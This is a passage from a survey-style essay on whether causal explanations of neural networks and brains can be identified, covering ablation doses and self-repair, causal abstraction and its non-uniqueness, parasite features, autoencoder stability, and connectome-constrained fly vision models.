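Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran an experiment of this kind on four models that judged whether statements were true. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers shifted these neurons' activity by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the activity is normal, at λ = −1 it has the value for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 downstream components contributed to the right answer,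 and fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons. If γ is negative, the component opposes them.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that exists before any ablation.

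Their evidence for this is good on the true-or-false task, but it is weaker support for their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that oppose the core neurons may be quite different elsewhere. The straight line also holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and some other smooth curve might fit about as well there.

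The dose scale also shows why common ablations are hard to compare. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Replacing the activity with the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between the statements. But many analysts set the activity to zero, which is as far below 2 as 2 is below 4, so it is a dose of −2 on this scale. This removes the signal but also pushes the neuron well below its value for the false statement.

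*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports opposition in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction to match. The paper does not find this pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers have found self-repair, so corrections between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

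*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed ten retrieval heads from the model Pythia-410M, one after another. Certain other heads normally suppress the copying of words from earlier text. By the tenth removal, this suppression had fallen almost to zero, while the net response of backup heads had grown. When the researchers instead left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected backup heads, those backup heads hardly responded. Their response to the removals must therefore depend on more than the loss of this direct input.

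A small effect from an ablation is therefore not evidence of a small role. In the example with a standing opposition, an analyst could hold the opposing component at −6 while removing the head. The score would then fall from 4 to −6, a drop of 10 instead of 4. Both measurements are correct, but the drop of 4 is the effect of removing the head when the network is free to respond, while the drop of 10 is what the head itself contributes. The analyst has to decide which of these the explanation is about.

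If disturbing some activity changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, that activity affects refusal under the conditions tested. But according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, even a large effect does not show that the activity is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would extend to new ways of bypassing the model's safeguards.

### How two hemispheres hold a plan

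Researchers may know what each component does but not how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues call this dependence the mechanism's organisation. They illustrate it with an experiment on mice from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016), which investigated how the brain holds on to a planned movement.

In a typical version of the task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits a second or two, and then licks left or right for water. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick. The pattern appears in this region in both hemispheres. Three simple hypotheses could explain how it persists.

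Each hemisphere could maintain the plan on its own, through neurons that keep one another active. If so, when an experimenter briefly silenced one side, that side would lose the plan and have no way to get it back.

The two hemispheres could instead be redundant, each able to hold the plan alone. If they also communicate, a silenced side could recover the plan from the other, unless the experimenter silenced both sides or cut the fibres between them.

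The hemispheres could also depend on each other, so that neither can hold the plan without continuous input from the other. Silencing one side would then destroy the plan in both, and so would cutting the fibres that connect them.

Li and colleagues silenced neurons in mice with light (optogenetics), and in some of them also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's hemispheres.

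| Intervention | If local | If redundant and connected | If mutually dependent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence one side | That side does not recover | That side recovers | Neither side recovers | That side recovered |
| Silence both sides | Neither recovers | Neither recovers | Neither recovers | Neither recovered |
| Cut the fibres | Both keep the plan | Both keep the plan | Both lose the plan | Both kept the plan |
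| Cut the fibres, then silence one side | That side does not recover | That side does not recover | Both have already lost the plan | That side did not recover |

Only the hypothesis of redundant, connected hemispheres predicts all four results. Silencing one side does not establish it, even though the three hypotheses make different predictions there, because some third region could have stored the plan and restored it. Silencing both sides counts against a third region but does not rule it out, because the silencing might have disrupted that region too, just as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. The last experiment is more convincing. One hemisphere was working normally, so a third region should have been able to restore the plan to the other, but the silenced side did not recover. Damage from cutting the fibres does not explain this failure, since each side could still hold the plan when it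 was not silenced.

According to *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), Janelia Research Campus' own account of the research, existing models predicted that a silenced region would resume its activity where it had left off and stay behind schedule. In the mice, the activity caught up to where it would have been without the interruption. The researchers then rebuilt the models with two connected modules, each able to produce the activity on its own, and all of them worked. The experiments therefore identified how the hemispheres depend on each other, but not which model correctly describes the circuit inside each hemisphere.

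Later experiments showed that this organisation varies between mice. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one. In many mice, the other side kept the plan. But in some, silencing the left side also erased the plan on the right, while silencing the right hardly affected the left. In these mice, neither side recovered the plan after the left had been silenced. This variation was hidden in the average across 27 mice, where silencing one side lowered the proportion of correct licks only from 83.9% to 77.3%.

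The working hemisphere must also resist disruption by the silenced hemisphere's abnormal activity, while the silenced hemisphere must respond to input from the working one in order to recover. These requirements seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that how strongly the hemispheres influence each other depends on the state of their activity.

The mice in the standard task felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When one hemisphere was dominant, it was always the left. Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, and the right hemisphere became dominant instead. So the task an animal has learned can change which hemisphere depends on the other, and a researcher who silences only one hemisphere may miss the dependence.

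## Can several causal explanations pass the same tests?

Li and colleagues could rule out two of their three accounts of how a mouse's hemispheres hold a plan, but someone could still propose a fourth that predicts the same results as the remaining one. Nobody could be sure whether more recordings from the mouse would distinguish the two. Researchers studying an artificial network, however, can read every unit on every input and set any unit to any value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to having unlimited power to record and alter a living brain. Missing data therefore can't be the reason two explanations of an artificial network pass the same tests.

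### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The first step is to write down a hypothesis about how the network does this, such as

S = x + y

output = S + z

Next, we specify a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Suppose the network has two hidden units, and we hypothesize that unit 1 corresponds to S and unit 2 to z.

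The test is an interchange intervention. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies the value of unit 1 from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 40, replacing S in the algorithm's first run with S from the second gives 30 + 3 = 33, so the network should also give 33. The table compares two networks that both add correctly.

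| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | x + y | x |
| Unit 2 | z | y + z |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Output with unit 1 copied from the run on 10, 20, 40 | 33 | 15 |
| Output with unit 2 copied from the run on 10, 20, 40 | 43 | 61 |

Network A passes. Network B fails whichever unit we match to S, because it adds y and z first.

In general, let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the map from network states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

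τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In practice, analysts test this on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

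Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one unit, so analysts often apply an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates, before the swap and undo it afterwards. Distributed alignment search learns this map by adjusting it until the swaps give the predicted outputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. No group of units corresponded to "the first pair matches", but researchers found this variable after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

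Changing coordinates also makes it easier for rival explanations to pass. Suppose network C has three hidden units that copy x, y and z, and an output unit that adds them. An analyst can describe the first two units by their sum, x + y, and their difference, x − y. Swapping the sum while holding the difference and z fixed always gives the output that the first algorithm predicts. But an analyst who uses y + z and y − z will find that network C also passes as a network that adds y and z first. Each analyst has found a quantity that controls the output in the predicted way, but neither has found the order of the additions, because network C adds all three numbers in one step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

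### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the standard tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in both ways analysts commonly use.

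One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count activity above 0.2 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. A reading was valid if every unit's gate was consistent with the gates that fed into it. The circuits had 535.8 valid readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

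The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR, tried matching their intermediate steps to every group of units, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 matches are better evidence than the circuits that several causal explanations can pass the same tests, because the matches passed tests in the intact network. A circuit that works with everything else removed is sufficient for XOR, but the intact network may not rely on it. Some of the matches may not conflict, since a value that one layer passes to the next is present in both. But two different algorithms also passed, which is harder to explain away.

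Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

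The researchers trained a large network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Recognizing digits is a toy problem compared with language, and the result may not hold for larger models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears at larger scales needs to show why.

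### A map that can align anything

In network C, a simple change of coordinates was enough to make two algorithms fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
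- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. If every input has its own pattern of activity, the map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the pattern and assigning whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into a pattern that leads to the right output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to have a distinct pattern for each input and some pattern that produces each output.

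The theorem shows that such a map exists, but an analyst might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on real networks. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and then has one give something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. With a sufficiently complex map, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. High interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network carries out an algorithm, unless the analyst limits the map.

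The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had a similar worry about computation in general. They argued that on a loose definition of "carrying out a computation", physical systems carry out far too many computations. Later definitions added causal requirements to prevent this. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind, because it applies to a definition that already includes those requirements.

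### Is a linear map strict enough?

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the maps' accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own performance. Cao and Yamins' reason for using linear maps between models and cortex also applies here, since later units begin by summing their inputs.

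But networks may not represent everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way, though in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable with a causal role like this. An analyst who allows only linear maps will miss any variable stored nonlinearly, but allowing complex maps may lead the analyst to find variables that the network doesn't have.

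Linear maps can also make a variable look like a cause when it has no effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with one extra unit whose activity, g, is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. This unit has no effect on anything else. Let n be the activity that determines the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". An analyst chooses the coordinates g and n − g, which is a reversible linear map. For a sentence about "the man", g and n are both −1, so n − g is 0. The analyst copies g = 1 from a sentence about "the woman" and holds n − g at 0. This makes n equal 1, which changes the verb to "are". The verb changes because the swap changes n directly, but the result makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

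The swap therefore breaks Woodward and Hitchcock's rule against routes that bypass the supposed cause. The analyst can easily miss this because only one number has changed in the new coordinates.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real models. In Pythia-1B, they learned a linear map that made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't agree with gender. Their other example is a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this includes a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to locate this variable. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, but removing the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, as language models often do, so this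 result alone doesn't prove that the model didn't use those dimensions.

The geometry is further evidence. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, ordinary sentences already lay in the region where an intervention would produce their own verb. Analysts can check other variables the same way. If an intervention has to move activity into a region that ordinary inputs never reach, it may have created the effect instead of revealing it.

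### New inputs and new training runs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network carries out an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map passes the test, because the map gives an experimenter complete control over the algorithm's variables. But they say that not every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after it has learned more. Suppose a child correctly judges whether two pairs of pictures are alike, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to judge correctly with pictures of arrows too.

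This requirement would have exposed at least one of the flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But their maps worked on new sentences that used names from training, and the parasite features also passed on held-out examples. So the new inputs must differ from the old ones in a way that the explanation implies is irrelevant. For instance, an explanation of how a model checks whether a price lies between two limits should still hold when the currency changes from dollars to lira. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of this kind.

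An explanation should also survive retraining. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this for the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activity from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, which correspond to directions in the layer's activity. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction.

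About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activity each time, so they were not just noise. Similarly, we can describe any point on a flat map by its distances north and east of a landmark, or by its distances northeast and northwest. The two pairs of axes have no direction in common, but they describe the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Features that they planted in a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other planted features nearly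 always did. For at least some unstable features, the plane may be a better candidate for what the network uses than any one direction in it.

Retraining also helps identify some explanations that only sound good. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Stability doesn't prove accuracy, though. An older type of autoencoder had 81% stable features but captured less of the network's activity (83% of the variance, compared with 89%). Gerasimov and colleagues retrained only the autoencoder, not GPT-2. Their results identify features that depend on the analyst's random starting point, but can't show whether a second GPT-2 would have the same features.

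Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They recommend looking for whatever stays constant and revising the level of the explanation to match. This is good advice for explaining what many networks have in common, but it is less helpful for explaining a single network, which may have solved the task in an unusual way. An explanation of that network could be correct even if it fits no retrained copy.

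### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps we should not expect a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and also has its own mechanism involving ion channels. Similarly, one sparse autoencoder may find a broad feature where a larger one finds several narrow ones. Williams and colleagues think that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different decompositions.

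This solves part of the problem. An account of a network's algorithm and an account of its individual units can both be true, and so can descriptions that use different axes for the same plane. But Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. If a unit is an AND gate under one explanation and an OR gate under another, an engineer who wants to change the network still doesn't know which explanation to rely on, even if we call them different perspectives.

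When several explanations pass the same tests, Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they are trying to determine, which interventions they use, and which hypotheses those interventions cannot distinguish. Anything that is true under all the remaining hypotheses is identifiable, even if the interventions cannot determine which hypothesis is correct. In network C, for example, the experiments show that raising any of the three inputs by one raises the output by one, but not which pair, if any, the network adds first.

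Whether two explanations can be distinguished also depends on the available experiments. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one of which is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, if the topic of a text always changes together with its sentiment in the data, no analysis of those data can separate the two. Separating them requires texts in which one changes without the other.

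### What this means for brains

Because of degeneracy, a biologist may not know which circuit a given animal has. Méloux and colleagues, however, knew every connection and every unit's activity in the small XOR networks and still found many explanations. A complete wiring diagram of a brain, with recordings from every cell, might therefore still fit several explanations. Real experiments are also far more limited, because nobody can record a mouse's entire brain during one trial, copy part of that activity exactly into another trial, and repeat this for thousands of pairs.

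Biologists have one advantage because many of their explanations refer to particular cells, such as LP and PY in a crab, which leaves no room for choosing new coordinates. Claims about patterns across thousands of cortical cells are more vulnerable to this problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that parasite features can also arise when analysts find a direction with a simple linear decoder and then push activity along it. An experimenter could make the same mistake by stimulating a pattern of cells that signals an animal's decision, if the stimulation also drove other activity that controls the movement.

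The experiments on untrained networks suggest a control for studies of the brain. Before concluding that a brain area carries out some algorithm, researchers can apply the same analysis to a simulated network with random connections. If the analysis finds the algorithm there too, it is too permissive for its result in the brain to count as evidence.

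## Do biological constraints bring a fitted model closer to the real mechanism?

Modellers can reduce the number of mechanisms that fit their data by building in what biologists know about a circuit. For example, they can let one model cell influence another only if the corresponding real cells share a synapse, or let a cell inhibit its targets but never excite them. Researchers have tested whether the remaining mechanisms are closer to the real one, mostly with models of flies and mice.

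### The wire and the switch

Rules like these usually represent something that limits what the real circuit can do. Ross, in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, calls such a factor a causal constraint and gives it four features:

- It limits the values that the outcome can take.
- It is external to the process that it limits.
- It is relatively fixed compared with the other causes.
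- It guides the outcome without triggering it.

Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a wire connects an electrical switch to either a bell or a light bulb. The switch determines only when a device turns on, and the placement of the wire determines only which device can turn on. Dretske calls the switch a "triggering cause" and the wire a "structuring cause". The wire has all four of Ross's features. While it runs to the bell, the bulb cannot light. It is distinct from the current that flows through it, it stays in place while the switch goes on and off, and connecting it does not ring the bell if the switch is off.

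The pathways of the nervous system resemble the wire. Damage to one spot in the motor cortex may paralyse an arm but not a leg or the face. According to Ross, this is because the pathways that start at that spot lead only to the arm. The damage brings on the paralysis, and the pathways determine where it appears.

The philosopher Marc Lange thinks that constraints explain non-causally. One of his examples is a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Another is that nobody in Königsberg ever took a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler proved that such a walk is possible only if no more than two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Lange says that the walk was never taken because it was impossible, and that this necessity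 is stronger than that of an ordinary law of nature. He also thinks that interventionism cannot account for such explanations, because the constraints are fixed and asking what would happen if they were different reveals nothing.

Neural pathways do not fit this description, because they differ between people and the differences have effects. The same viral damage to a spinal nerve can cause symptoms in different places in different patients, partly because their sensory nerves take different routes. If the damaged spot in the motor cortex had connected to the leg, the damage would have paralysed the leg. So we can use the pathways to answer a what-if-things-had-been-different question, which makes them causes on Woodward's account.

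Ross seems right about this, although part of Lange's view still applies. A complete list of connections logically determines whether any route leads from the damaged spot to the leg, but injury or surgery could change the connections themselves. Similarly, no intervention could change Euler's theorem, but Königsberg could have built an eighth bridge between two of the areas. Only two areas would then have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible.

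A wiring diagram supports one kind of prediction very strongly. If no route of any kind leads from area B to area A, silencing B cannot affect A, whatever the properties of the cells. But the diagram does not specify how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds, so it leaves open what the circuit does.

### A fly's motion detectors without any recordings

A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections in all or part of a nervous system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the activity of a fly's neurons from a connectome and knowledge of the task the neurons perform. They did not fit their model to any recordings of neural activity.

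Their model covers 64 types of cell in the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. It contains 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns that each correspond to one point in the visual field. The voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows the equation

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + Iᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ)

where τᵢ is the neuron's time constant, rᵢ its resting voltage and Iᵢ its input from outside the network. The function f replaces negative values with zero. The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

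wᵢⱼ = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and other biological data supply their sign, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Nobody had measured the other quantities for the whole circuit. The researchers assumed that all neurons of a type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and that the strength per synapse depends only on the types of the two neurons. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five, but five from a Tm3 cell may be stronger or weaker than either. One very large cell counts as two types, so the model has 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synaptic strengths, for a total of 734 free parameters. Without the connectome, it would have had well over a million.

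Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted these parameters by training the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from an animated film. A separate decoder produced the estimates, using only the network's activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with earlier ones, so the 734-parameter network had to perform that comparison.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, which arrived at different parameter values, and compared their responses with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening. The median response across the models was correct for all 32, and the version that performed best on the task was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving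 dark edges, and that the cells that supply their input do not distinguish directions. The models made some mistakes, such as the best group predicting the wrong response to brief flashes in Tm4 cells.

To find out which information the predictions depended on, Lappalainen and colleagues removed some of it and repeated the experiment.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether a cell distinguishes directions | Which direction it prefers |
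|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, but only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Training, signs and cell-to-cell connections, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |

The wiring and the training were therefore both necessary, but for different predictions. A network with random parameters already had the right preferences for light or dark, probably because these depend mainly on the signs of the connections. If light excites a cell that inhibits a second cell, the second will tend to prefer darkness, and if the second inhibits a third, the third will tend to prefer light. Getting all 32 cell types right is good evidence that the wiring and the signs are accurate, but weak evidence that training found the fly's mechanism for detecting motion. A referee also noted in the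 journal's *Peer Review File* that even models that did badly on the task could reproduce these preferences.

The results for direction are more informative because a network needs suitable time constants and synaptic strengths, as well as the right wiring, to distinguish one direction from another.

### One wiring diagram, three kinds of motion detector

The 50 versions had the same wiring and task, but they did not all detect motion in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues give the example of a cell called T4c, which in real flies responds to bright edges moving upwards. It did the same in one group of models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and did not distinguish directions in a third.

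In the group that matched the fly, Mi1 and Tm3 quickly excite T4c when a bright edge reaches the centre of its patch of the visual field. Mi4 inhibits T4c after a delay when the edge reaches the upper part of the patch. An edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so the inhibition comes too late to prevent a response. An edge moving downwards reaches the upper part first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation from the centre.

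Another cell, Mi9, inhibits T4c from the opposite side. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to darkness. The group with downward-preferring T4c cells had these preferences reversed, so a bright edge caused inhibition from below instead of above.

The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group without a preference. Across all 50 models, lower error correlated with more realistic direction selectivity (0.60). But the upward and downward groups differed in error by less than half a percent, so someone who did not already know what T4c does would have had only weak grounds for choosing between the two groups.

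The abstract of the paper's first version said that measurements of connectivity alone were enough to predict the activity. A referee called this incorrect, because the researchers had also used knowledge of the task and needed recordings of T4 cells to choose the realistic models. Such recordings exist for the fly's motion detectors because biologists have studied them for decades, but similar recordings may be hard to obtain for other circuits.

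However, keeping only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion was enough to select the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9 as well. When the wiring is known, a recording from one cell also limits what its neighbours can be doing.

### How many cells must an experimenter record?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how much such recordings can reveal. Like Dabholkar and Barak, they fitted student networks to the activity of a teacher network, here using only some of its cells. But these students had exactly the teacher's wiring and lacked only the properties of individual cells, such as how strongly each responds to its input.

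A single cell that excites itself shows why these properties matter. Suppose its activity follows

h(t+1) = g h(t)

where g depends on how strongly the cell responds. If g is 0.5, an activity of 1 falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. If g is 1, the activity stays at 1 indefinitely, so the cell can store a memory. Both cells have the same wiring diagram, but recording either of them for two time steps would reveal g.

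*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, reports that in larger networks, students could have the teacher's wiring and perform the same task but have different dynamics. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity. Students with the wiring then also predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons, which students without the wiring could not do.

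The number of neurons an experimenter must record depends on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns in it), not on the size of the network. In the fly's head-direction system, for example, many cells together track a single quantity, the direction the fly is facing, so recordings from a few of them should reveal a lot about the others. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied their method to this system and to a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. Their theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

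The teacher and the student followed the same kind of equation, but no modeller's equation describes real neurons exactly. The fly model, for example, leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that modify how cells respond. A student with the wrong equation might match the recorded neurons because unrealistic cell properties compensate for the error.

A model that predicts the activity of unrecorded cells may still fail to predict how those cells will respond when perturbed. The crab experiments showed that circuits with similar activity can respond differently to a perturbation, and *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same problem in circuits whose wiring stays fixed.

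Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that a connectome is most useful when each neuron has few connections, because fewer synaptic strengths then remain unknown. They tested this by building networks that classify handwritten digits, treating them as the real circuits, and training new networks with the same connections on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of matching neurons was 0.85 when the original network had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80%. When the new network also had noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density.

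A referee doubted that the low correlation in dense networks shows a difference in mechanism. When almost every neuron connects to every other, a neuron's connections don't distinguish it from the others, so the new network may carry out the same computation with its neurons in a different order. The high correlations with estimated strengths are also weaker evidence than they seem, because training explicitly rewarded the new network for staying close to those estimates.

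### Does the fly's own wiring matter?

Even if a model with real wiring does well, a network with different wiring might do equally well. One of the fly study's referees asked for a comparison with artificial networks that shared the fly brain's general statistics but had different connections. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, made such a comparison, but of how quickly the networks learn rather than how well they predict neural activity.

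Dhiman trained the fly network and randomly rewired versions of it to detect the direction of a moving edge. When both started from random parameters, the fly network had no advantage in error. It had a lower error than a rewired network (0.514 compared with 0.698 after five training steps) only when both started from parameters that earlier training had adapted to the fly's wiring. With random starting parameters, the fly network had slightly lower activity than the rewired one, but this difference disappeared when the rewiring preserved each cell's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

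These controls show that the apparent advantage came from how Dhiman set up the first comparison, but they are much weaker evidence that the wiring makes no difference to learning. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, when the networks had errors of about 0.5. If the error is an average over the two coordinates of the direction, a decoder that always answered zero would also score 0.5, so the networks had probably learned very little. The version that preserved each cell's number of connections also left at least two thirds of the original connections in place.

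*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the fly model with fully trained networks that had the same equations and the same information about which cell types connect, but not the individual connections, synapse counts or signs. One of these networks had about as many connections as the fly model and estimated motion in new film clips with 2% lower error. So a network does not need the fly's wiring to perform the task, and good performance is not evidence that a network has the fly's mechanism. However, the comparison network had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters, while the fly model had 734.

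The researchers then trained decoders to judge from each network's activity whether an approaching object would hit the fly. The networks without detailed wiring were more robust than the fly model to almost every kind of disturbance to the images. Real flies also make mistakes, and an accurate model should make the same ones, so this result does not count against the fly model as an explanation.

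One of these mistakes is the reverse-phi illusion. If a moving pattern swaps its dark and bright areas between one moment and the next, flies turn as though it were moving in the opposite direction. A classic model of motion detection accounts for this. Let C₁ and C₂ be the brightness at two neighbouring points, relative to the average. The detector calculates

g = C₁(t − d) C₂(t) − C₂(t − d) C₁(t)

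where d is a short delay. If a bright spot moves from point 1 to point 2, C₁(t − d) and C₂(t) are both high, so g is positive. Swapping dark and bright between the two moments reverses the signs of C₁(t) and C₂(t), and therefore also the sign of g.

When Garcia-Duran and colleagues showed the fly model an approaching object whose contrast reversed at intervals, the model's estimated probability of a collision fell sharply at each reversal and then recovered. They also designed surface patterns that minimized g, without using the network. These patterns lowered the estimated probability to about 0.3, although the object was on a collision course.

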